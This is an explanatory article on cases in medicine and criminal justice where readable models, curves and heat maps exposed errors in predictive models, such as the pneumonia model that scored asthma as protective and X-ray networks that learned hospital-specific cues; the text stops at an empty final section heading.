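# Cases in medicine and law where a model's explanation exposed an error

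## What counts as an explanation that found an error

Hospitals, courts and probation services use predictive models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, how likely a patient is to die, or whether a prisoner will offend again. A model here is any calculation that turns recorded facts about a case into an estimate. Models range from sums a clerk could do by hand to neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. An explanation is any account of how the model reaches its outputs, such as a readable formula, an overlay marking the parts of an image that mattered, an altered image that changes the output, or a list of the factors that counted. Several times since the 1990s, someone reading such an explanation has discovered that a model was wrong, or that it was giving right answers for a bad reason.

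Right answers given for a bad reason are harder to catch than wrong answers, because people usually test a model by counting its right answers. Suppose a team collects 100 chest scans, 50 from each of two hospitals. North Hospital takes emergencies, and 45 of its 50 scans show pneumonia. South Hospital mostly scans people before routine surgery, and only 5 of its 50 scans show pneumonia. Only North's technicians place a small metal letter in the corner of every scan. A model that answers "pneumonia" when the letter is present and "no pneumonia" otherwise would be right on 45 scans from each hospital, or 90 out of 100, without using any information about the patients' lungs.

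The usual precaution, testing the model on scans held out at random, doesn't reveal that it relies on the metal letter in the image. Suppose the model trains on 80 scans and is tested on the other 20. Those 20 come from the same two hospitals in roughly the same proportions, so the letter predicts the diagnosis as well as it did in training, and the model gets about 18 right. A model that examined the lungs and erred one time in ten would also get about 18 right. At a third hospital, where half the patients are ill and nobody uses metal letters, the model that relies on the letter labels every scan healthy and is right half the time.

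Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy version of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and all three rules work equally well on new pictures laid out the same way. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

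Real data can be almost as lopsided as the invented scans. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed the disease, against 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The letter-reader has an AUC of 0.9 on its own two hospitals and 0.5 at the third. Ranking every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the image, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. An AUC from 0.8 to 0.9 is customarily considered good or very good, according to the Dutch Justice and Security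 Inspectorate's report on risk scores in probation work, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026).

A network that Zech and colleagues trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. The Indiana score comes from an external test, which uses data from a place or source not used in training. A drop that large suggests a problem but doesn't identify it, since hospitals differ in many ways, and Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess what else contributed. A good external score doesn't rule out an error either. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites work on COVID-19 diagnosis in which networks had learned the patient's position during the scan. The researchers who did that work concluded that external data alone could not ensure reliability. If the outside hospital also puts its sickest patients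 in the same position, a network that relies on position can still score well there.

Explanation is supposed to fill this gap. Someone who can see that the letter-reading model's answer depends entirely on the corner of the scan can tell that something is wrong without testing the model at a third hospital. This works only if the explanation accurately describes the model, and if the person looks at it and recognises that a metal letter is not a symptom.

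### Models, explanations and shortcuts

A model is transparent when a person can read its full calculation and recompute the result. A black-box model does not allow this, either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Image-reading networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts and parole boards use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box because the company does not disclose its formula.

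Transparency has little to do with whether a model counts as artificial intelligence. Dutch probation officers use OxRec, a published formula with a short list of inputs, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. The Dutch inspectorate classes it as a high-risk AI system. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use it as an example in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to ask where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. Anyone with the formula can check a score by hand, whether or not OxRec legally counts as AI.

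A transparent model's calculation is its own explanation. A black box needs a separate method to explain it, and the resulting explanation can be wrong about the model. Rudin argues that if the explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time misdescribes it the other 10 per cent, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

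Some explanations concern one decision and others concern the whole model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) makes this division for image models. The most common way to explain one decision is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Say a model puts a patient's risk of death at 12 per cent when the average is 8. An attribution might give plus 5 points for age, plus 2 for low blood pressure and minus 3 for a previous illness. In an image the inputs are pixels, and colouring them by their influence produces a heat map, also called a saliency map. Another method produces a counterfactual image by altering the scan as little as possible until the model changes its answer, which shows what the answer depended on. If a model relied on a letter in the corner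 of a chest scan, the heat map would highlight that corner, and the counterfactual image would be the same chest with the letter painted out.

Heat maps explain less than they seem to, because they show which pixels influenced a model's answer but not how the model used them. Rudin shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly alike.

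An explanation of the whole model might be a curve showing how predicted risk changes with age across all patients, or the full list of weights in a score. It can expose a bad rule that affects thousands of decisions, but it will not show that a clerk ticked the wrong box on one person's form.

The metal letter is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease or legal fact in question. Treatment can also create shortcuts. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which 80 per cent of the training X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the tube doctors insert to treat it. The model may learn to find the tube, which would make it least useful for patients who have not yet been treated. The tutorial suggests adding many X-rays that show a tube but no collapsed lung.

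Confounding is a link between two things that arises from a third. North Hospital's scans are likely to show pneumonia because of the patients it chooses, and its technicians habitually mark them with a letter, so the letter and pneumonia occur together though neither causes the other. The hospital is the confounder and the letter is the shortcut. Machine-learning papers often use both words for the cue (here, the letter), which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against. The same survey distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data was collected, and more data of the same sort removes neither kind.

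### Four kinds of error

The documented cases involve errors of four kinds, and they call for different repairs.

A model can learn a wrong pattern from its data even when every record is accurate. The letter-reader learned a wrong pattern, and so did real pneumonia networks that picked up hospital-specific markers and a model from the 1990s that treated asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk of death. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that the records in the asthma case correctly showed who died under the care they received, but the question was who would be in danger if everyone received the same care.

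A sound model can also receive a wrong input about one person. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people filling in the form make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 73 per cent. Some inputs are hard to call right or wrong because they are opinions. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that New York's version of the form asks the evaluator whether a prisoner appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was denied parole because of a high COMPAS score. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the company treated the model's weights as proprietary, so he had to work out for himself what had gone wrong.

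Other errors are in the formula or the program. The data and the published method may both be correct, but the software calculates something else. The Dutch inspectors found that the probation service's OxRec software had swapped two formulas since its introduction in 2018, applying the one for prisoners to people who had not been in prison, and vice versa.

The remaining kind of error is a mistaken practice by doctors or judges that the model has accurately captured. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so the risk of death should rise with it. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) plotted that risk against creatinine for intensive-care patients. The risk peaks at 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, which coincides with a cut-off in standard severity scores, and then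 falls. They suggest that doctors treat patients above such thresholds aggressively, and that some patients below them might have benefited from the same treatment.

That curve could go under two of these headings, because what counts as the error depends on how a hospital uses the model, even when the data and calculations are the same. A hospital that used it to decide whom to treat would be acting on a wrong pattern, since the model rates some of the sickest patients as safer than they would be without treatment. If the hospital used it to review its own practices instead, the curve might show a mistake by its doctors.

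### Three questions to put to each case

It matters whether an explanation raised the suspicion of an error or only illustrated a suspicion somebody already had, because there are other ways to find errors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists explanation as one of four ways to detect a shortcut, alongside studying the model's performance, disturbing the data to see what changes, and causal analysis. Suppose the model that relies on the letter in the corner of the image fails at the third hospital, and the team then makes a heat map that highlights the corner. The map helps them see what to fix, but the external test found the error, and patients at that hospital may already have been harmed. If a radiologist reviewing heat maps had noticed the highlighted corner before anything failed, that would be much stronger evidence that explanation works as a safeguard.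 The order of events can be hard to recover from a finished paper, which often shows the heat map next to the failure it depicts.

An explanation of a black box, such as a heat map, is a claim about the model that may be false, so an error it suggests remains a hypothesis until an independent check confirms it. Rudin's example is the analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in model could use race and reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never does. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading the formula, because it is secret. Where checks are possible, they include recomputing the score by hand, removing the suspect cue and running the model again, testing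 at another hospital, and comparing the program with the published formula.

The significance of a finding depends partly on whether the system was in use and what was corrected. A shortcut in a model used only for research harmed nobody, and finding it shows only that explanation can work when specialists have time and full access. OxRec had been informing advice to courts for seven years when the inspectors warned the probation organisations in July 2025, and those organisations then began to change the software. A correction may also apply to only one person, as when a prisoner receives a new score but the form stays the same for everyone else. In some cases the finding was published but no working system changed, which is a weaker result than the publication may suggest.

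The cases come from research papers, court records, inspection reports and journalism, which record different things. A paper usually documents the method in detail but may have no patients to follow up. A court file or magazine article covers one person closely, but often without access to the model.

All of these sources favour successes. Papers and news stories report explanations that exposed a startling flaw, but usually not those that someone studied without noticing the flaw. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, observes that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results in machine learning, links this bias to a higher share of false positives among published findings. Because failed attempts usually go unreported, nobody can calculate a success rate.

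The bias also affects which errors appear in the published cases. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that most people who inspect heat maps do so one image at a time and assume they can see the cue. But networks can, for instance, tell a patient's sex from a brain scan using features that clinicians generally cannot identify. A person looking at a heat map will find a shortcut like a metal letter in the corner, so the published cases probably overrepresent shortcuts that people can see.

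## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

The asthma error was easy to see because it first appeared as a single written rule. In the mid-1990s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that pneumonia was the sixth leading cause of death in the United States and led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987. A model that identified low-risk patients would save money and spare them a hospital stay.

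The group had records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record included findings from the first 48 hours of the stay and whether the patient died in hospital. The group wanted to know which patients would be safe without hospital care, but every patient in the data was an inpatient, so the models could learn only who died while receiving that care.

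### The rule, and the network nobody read

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the methods on trial, a rule learner. One program generated a large set of if-then rules, and another chose the subset with the lowest misclassification cost. One rule labelled patients low risk if they were under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood was above 47.5. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, the chosen rules classified 98.9 per cent of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 422 of those patients died. When wrongly classifying a patient as low risk counted 30 times as much as the opposite mistake, the rules classified 1,521 patients as low risk, of whom 15 died, close to the 1 per cent mortality the project's clinicians were prepared to accept.

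The asthma rule comes from later accounts by Rich Caruana, who trained the project's neural network as a graduate student. It isn't among the examples that Ambrosino and colleagues print. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight into intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

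This explanation was expert judgement. Caruana qualified it with "probably" in a 2017 account, while Caruana, Lou and colleagues stated outright in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that such patients usually went directly to intensive care. Neither account describes anyone comparing the treatment of patients with and without asthma. The pattern itself is better supported. Lengerich and colleagues found it again in the same database and report that it does not depend on the type of model used. It therefore wasn't a quirk of the rule learner, but this doesn't establish its cause.

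The neural network was the project's most accurate model. On one dataset it reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. On the 14,199 patients its lead was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods on those patients using a measure closer to the intended use, the share of predicted survivors who died. All eight were within 1 per cent of one another. Giving up the network may therefore have made little difference for these patients.

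The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. They knew ways to fix that one problem, such as retraining without asthma patients, but the network had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could list. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example that if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home. The team therefore gave up the network and used logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one visible number.

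The team was choosing a model for a clinical trial and dropped the network before using it on any patients, though people often retell the story as if a hospital had used it and harmed patients with asthma. Cooper and colleagues' study used only existing records, as did the project's later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005). The team found the asthma rule in a different model and reasonably inferred that the network had learned it too, but they never checked.

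Ambrosino and colleagues recognized the general danger at the time. They list among their study's limitations that any model built on these data relies on the assumption that groups of inpatients with low death rates would do no worse at home. It is unclear whether the asthma rule prompted this caveat or came after it. The caveat applied to all patients, while the rule identified a specific group for whom the assumption probably failed.

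### A model drawn as curves

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a transparent type of model, the generalized additive model. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

Each x is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and each function f turns that fact into a number of points. The baseline, b0, is the same for everyone. E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to a scale on which points can be added without producing a risk below 0 or above 100 per cent. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual scale is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

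Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. A straight line fits a risk that rises steadily, but not the risk from body temperature, which is high at both extremes. In the 1990s the project handled this by having doctors divide each measurement into ranges (18 to 39, 40 to 54 and so on for age) and giving each range its own weight. In the newer model each f can take any shape, and Caruana and colleagues built each one from many small decision trees.

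Each f depends on a single input, so it can be drawn as a curve, with the input along the bottom and the points up the side. The curve for age stays at about −0.27 until age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. To score a patient by hand, a person would read one value off each curve, add the values to the baseline and convert the total to a probability.

Some facts matter in combination, so the model can also include terms with two inputs, f(xi, xj), each shown as a coloured grid. The grid for age and cancer shows risk rising with age in patients without cancer, while among patients with cancer the youngest are at greatest risk, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. The model includes ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features, which makes 56 graphs in all.

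Of the 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent died. After training on 9,847 of them, the model scored an AUC of 0.857 on the remaining 4,352, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Two black-box methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. These gaps are small, but they show that a readable model did not require sacrificing accuracy on these data. The asthma graph again put patients with asthma below zero, which by 2015 illustrated a problem already known from the rule discovered in the 1990s.

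### One patient's score

Lengerich and colleagues found that in these data a history of asthma cuts the odds of death by 20 per cent, after adjusting for everything else on record. For a patient without asthma whose risk equals the average, 10.86 per cent, the odds of death are 0.1086 divided by 0.8914, or about 0.122. For an otherwise identical patient with asthma, the odds are 0.8 times that, or 0.0975, which gives a probability of 0.0975 divided by 1.0975, or 8.9 per cent.

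The same arithmetic works for the two other conditions with reductions in that study, a history of chest pain (more than 30 per cent) and chronic lung disease (18 per cent). The reductions compound because the model adds points on a logarithmic scale, which is the same as multiplying odds.

| Patient | Odds of death multiplied by | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk, none of the three conditions | 1 | 10.86% |
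| With chronic lung disease | 0.82 | 9.1% |
| With asthma | 0.80 | 8.9% |
| With chest pain | 0.70 | 7.9% |
| With all three | 0.46 | 5.3% |

A patient with asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain would have less than half the predicted risk of an otherwise identical patient with none of them.

Whether two percentage points matter depends on the hospital's threshold for admission. If it admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent, it admits the patient without asthma and sends the patient with asthma home. No sensible hospital would set the threshold that high, but the problem persists at lower ones. At a threshold of 2 per cent, the hospital would send home patients with asthma who would have scored between 2 and about 2.5 per cent without it. At home they would lose the rapid, intensive care that, if the doctors were right, had made their risk look low.

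### What else the curves exposed

The rule learner produced no rule about chest pain or chronic lung disease, so the 1990s team never discussed them. Caruana and colleagues noticed both only when they could examine the graphs one by one. They suspected the same cause as for asthma, early and aggressive care, and wrote that they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. Caruana believes the old network had learned the chest pain pattern too. If so, the rules had revealed only some of the network's faults, which would vindicate the team's reason for rejecting it.

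Chest pain also shows why it matters to know what an input records. The 2015 study labels it "history of chest pain", and Caruana explains the lower risk by saying that such patients are already under medical care and pay attention to their breathing. In the list of variables that Cooper and colleagues published in 1997, the matching entry appears to be pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If that is what the hospitals recorded, many of these patients may have had no earlier heart or chest trouble, and their lower risk needs a different explanation. Perhaps the pain made them go to hospital sooner, which would produce the same graph.

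The heart rate graph was the oddest. It showed high risk at very low and very high rates but no variation in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range that covers nearly every healthy adult. Caruana and colleagues checked and found that no patient had a recorded value in that range and that 91 per cent had a recorded heart rate of zero.

These patients did have a pulse, but the company that compiled the database entered a zero whenever a value was normal or the notes did not mention it. Cooper and colleagues had explained this in a note under their list of variables, so the explanation had been in print for 18 years when Caruana and colleagues found it through the graph. This is the best confirmed of the findings in the pneumonia data, because the documentation establishes it without any medical argument. The coding could also cause trouble in practice, because a hospital that entered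 a true heart rate of 80 would get a prediction from a part of the curve that no patient's data had shaped. The model's AUC did not reveal the problem, because the test patients' data were coded the same way as the training data.

### Editing the curves

An additive model is easy to alter because its terms are separate. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the asthma term by either deleting it, so that asthma adds no points, or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. They centre every term's graph to average zero over the training patients, so deleting a term doesn't push everybody's predicted risk up or down.

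For the average patient in the table, deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk with asthma from 8.9 back to about 10.9 per cent. That may still be too low, because the doctors thought asthma was a serious danger. Redrawing the term to add 0.2 points would raise the risk to about 13 per cent. Nobody can use the data to check whether 0.2 is right, because they include no patients with asthma and pneumonia who went without hospital care.

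Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a program called GAM Changer that lets people make such repairs by selecting part of a curve and flattening, smoothing or dragging it. They tried it on the pneumonia model, with a machine-learning researcher making the edits while discussing them with a physician and two other researchers over a video call. They removed the effect of asthma, which they called a conservative edit because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk score. They also changed the age curve in two places. Risk jumped between 86 and 87, which could have led a hospital to underestimate the risk for people just below that age, so they drew a steady slope from 81 to 87. Past 100, the predicted risk fell to roughly that of patients 30 years younger. The data included few patients of that age, and physicians were unwilling to deny care to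 centenarians on such evidence, so the team held the curve level.

Levelling the curve affected 28 patients in the loaded sample and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. A change that small can't establish whether the edit was right, because a bad edit to a rare group would also have little effect on overall accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also edited a model that estimated whether a child needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the team had trained it on 26,564 young patients. The model's temperature curve spiked at 96°F, and the physician smoothed out the spike because there is no biological reason for 96 to be more dangerous than 95. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether medicine brought the fever down, which delayed sepsis treatment beyond the period the model covered. If left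 in the model, the dip could have made children with high fevers look safer than they were. In the physician's view, removing unpredictable behavior makes a model much safer.

The physician left some odd shapes in the model's risk curves unchanged. For example, risk stayed flat over a wide range of moderately fast breathing rates, probably because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without having sepsis. Someone who didn't know this might have replaced the flat stretch with a tidier straight slope and made the model worse.

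Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) inspected a model more systematically in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*. They used 15,589 intensive-care stays at the University Hospital Münster to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Their model had 85 terms, 80 with one input and five with two. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, then went through every term's graph in four hours, or about three minutes per graph. They found problems in 33 graphs and removed 18 terms.

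Some of the removals resemble the heart-rate discovery. Five curves concerned a test of how long blood takes to clot. The team recognised from the distribution of values that the hospital had changed its measurement method in 2019, so what the model had learned from the old measurements no longer applied. Another curve gave patients with a moderately low proportion of red blood cells a higher risk than patients with even fewer, which contradicts medical knowledge. Most often, though, the team removed a term because they couldn't work out what it meant. They removed all five terms with two inputs for that reason, although these ranked as the model's five most important.

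The AUC rose from 0.646 with all 85 terms to 0.680 with the remaining 67. Dropping the two-input terms accounts for this gain, because the same model had an AUC of 0.681 with its 80 single curves before those terms were added. Removing 13 of the single curves made little difference. Hegselmann and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the inspection helped the model generalise, which gives the doctors' medical judgement too much credit. The clotting-time curves may still have been worth removing, since patients measured by the new procedure would only become common later.

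The team reported that its members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that the less they understood a curve, the more they trusted that the model had found something. They kept 15 curves in which they had identified a problem. They kept the age curve even though nobody could explain its peak at 60. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that a different group of doctors would have removed different terms.

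Wang and colleagues found the same disagreement when seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. Five thought one unexpected slope made sense, but two of them flattened it anyway. One of the two worried that editing had become too easy: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." No patient had yet benefited from any of these repairs when the studies appeared. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, and Hegselmann and colleagues had tested theirs only on past stays.

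### Where the error lay

Like the fall in risk at high creatinine levels, the asthma pattern is an error only for some uses of the model. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for the future care of survivors should want the pattern in its model, because its forecasts would be worse without it. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he calls the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

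An external test would not have caught the problem, because outcomes at any hospital that treats asthma aggressively would agree with the model. The training data already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states. The repaired model would, if anything, do slightly worse than the original on an external test.

A proper check would require data on how patients with asthma fare at home. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to evaluate their rules on a newer study that included outpatients. That would help, but doctors choose whom to send home and would presumably choose the mildest cases. Sometimes there is no comparison group. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. However many of these patients it treats, its records can't show how they would do without aspirin.

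Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model is not enough to fix the error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 8 per cent of them die, against 10 per cent of the others. Wheezing makes no difference to anyone's risk, but 60 of the patients with asthma wheeze, compared with only 100 of the other 900. A model trained on data that includes asthma will correctly ignore wheezing. A model trained without it will score wheezing as protective, because 9.25 per cent of wheezing patients die, against 9.9 per cent of the rest. This error is smaller and harder to recognise than the original, and it also affects the 100 wheezing patients who do not have asthma.

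Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining shifts the model's other curves. Caruana therefore advises leaving suspicious features in during training, so that the pattern collects in a term where people can see it, and editing that term afterwards. Editing after training leaves the other curves unchanged, but they may already be distorted, since features that overlap with asthma may have absorbed part of its effect.

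Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, which seems true, since most people know asthma is a breathing disorder. But it took doctors to work out why the rule held and to decide which of the sepsis curves to leave unchanged. The chest pain term is even harder to judge, because a layperson has no strong expectation about it and the specialists' explanation may rest on a misleading label.

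Similar patterns still appear in new data. Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026), in *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, analysed American hospital stays from 2017. After adjusting for other conditions, they found that patients with Alzheimer's disease who had difficulty swallowing had 43 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital than those who did not. Swallowing trouble lets food into the lungs and usually signals advanced disease. Alkam and colleagues suggest that staff may intervene earlier with these patients and watch them more closely at meals. Another possible explanation is that patients who died soon after arrival never had their swallowing assessed. The study tested neither explanation.

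The other model was a black box of combined decision trees. Feature attribution ranked swallowing difficulty among its most influential inputs, and for some patients the condition could raise the predicted risk. A doctor who read only the attributions might think the condition was a danger sign, while reading only the regression would lead them to think it was protective.

The regression also contains a reverse case, in which patients who received palliative care had about six times the odds of dying. Alkam and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that palliative care kills people. Few would, because most people know that hospitals offer it to patients who are already dying. Readers could more easily misread the figure for swallowing, because the reason for it is not common knowledge.

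## Heat maps that pointed to hospital markers and skin ink

The asthma rule was readable because the hospital records had a column for asthma. An X-ray network's input is instead a grid of brightness values, none of which means anything by itself, so nobody can draw a curve for "metal letter" or "hazy lung". The usual substitute is a heat map. Two findings from 2018 and 2019 show how much a heat map can contribute and how much has to come from other evidence. One concerned pneumonia networks that relied on differences between hospitals, and the other a skin cancer network that reacted to surgical ink.

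### Making a class activation map

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), a paper on locating objects in photographs, describes one of the simplest heat maps, the class activation map. It requires a network that ends with these steps. Each of the many units in the last image-processing layer responds to some visual pattern and produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording how strongly that pattern appears in each part of the image. To score a possible answer, the network averages each feature map into one number, multiplies that number by a weight it has learned for that answer, and adds up the results.

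Suppose an X-ray is divided into nine squares and the network has only two units, one that responds to haze and one that responds to metal edges. Their weights for the answer "pneumonia" are 1 and 2, respectively.

```
Haze (weight 1)     Metal (weight 2)     Weighted sum
0  0  0             0  0  4              0  0  8
0  1  0             0  0  0              0  1  0
0  2  0             0  0  0              0  2  0
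```

The haze values total 3 and the metal values total 4, so the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. (Using totals instead of averages makes every number nine times larger but doesn't change the proportions.) To make the heat map, a program calculates the same weighted sum in each square before adding up the squares. The nine results also total 11, so the map divides the whole score among the parts of the image. The corner with the metal accounts for 8 of the 11 points.

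The general formula is

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

Here f_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), w_k^c is the weight of that feature map for class c (the answer), and M_c(x, y) is the value of the heat map at that position. The program then stretches the grid to the size of the image and overlays it in colour.

Stretching the grid over the image makes the heat map look more precise than it is. The pneumonia networks described below took images of 224 by 224 pixels and produced grids of 7 by 7, so a smooth-looking overlay contains only 49 values. Each value also reflects some of the surrounding image, because earlier layers combine neighbouring pixels.

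Many networks don't end in the way this method requires. Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers from several existing networks and retrained them, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, avoids the rebuilding. It calculates how much the score would change if each value in a feature map rose slightly, and uses the average of those changes as the weight:

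α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c / ∂A_ij^k

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

A^k is feature map k, Z is the number of squares in it, and y^c is the score for class c. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, so the map L^c shows only evidence for class c. Grad-CAM gives the same weights as a class activation map on the kind of network that Zhou and colleagues used.

On other networks, the averaging can mislead. Suppose the haze unit detects equally strong haze in the top left and bottom middle squares, but the later layers use haze only from the bottom middle. The average change is still positive, and Grad-CAM applies it to the whole feature map, so both squares light up equally even though the top left square contributed nothing to the score.

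A plain gradient map uses individual pixels instead of feature maps. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how much the score for one answer changes when each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. They used only the size of the change, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it. The map is much finer than 49 squares, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps of this type look almost the same whether the answer is "cat" or "dog". A gradient also measures only the effect of a small change. If a metal letter is so bright that dimming it slightly doesn't affect the score, the letter can look unimportant even when removing it would change the answer.

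### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The pneumonia rates that let a model score 0.861 without using an image came from a preprint. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published the journal version in 2018 as *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University, for a total of 158,323. They reproduced CheXNet, a published pneumonia network, and trained versions of it on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images, and both together. They used the Indiana images only as an external test of the pneumonia networks.

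| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Training on pooled data made the network no better at telling ill patients from healthy ones within a hospital. The pooled network scored 0.733 on the NIH's X-rays alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's, about the same as the networks trained at each hospital. It seemed much better only when it was tested on the hospitals' X-rays together. Zech and colleagues think it had probably adjusted its predictions to each hospital's pneumonia rate.

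That adjustment could add so much because AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in most pairs the two patients came from different hospitals. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other X-rays came from the NIH. In roughly 73 per cent of the pairs, therefore, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly without detecting any signs of pneumonia.

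The problem is easier to see in false alarms. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network would catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. The pooled network flagged 29 per cent of patients without pneumonia on new X-rays from the two hospitals that supplied its training data. At Indiana it caught 38 of the 39 cases but also flagged 77 per cent of patients without the disease, or about 2,900 people.

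The pooled network still did at least as well at Indiana as the two networks trained on a single hospital. Indiana had only 39 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the pooled network's AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885, so the ranking of the three networks is uncertain. The clearest error was the AUC estimate of 0.931, which would have led a buyer to expect far better results than a new hospital would get.

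### What the published maps showed

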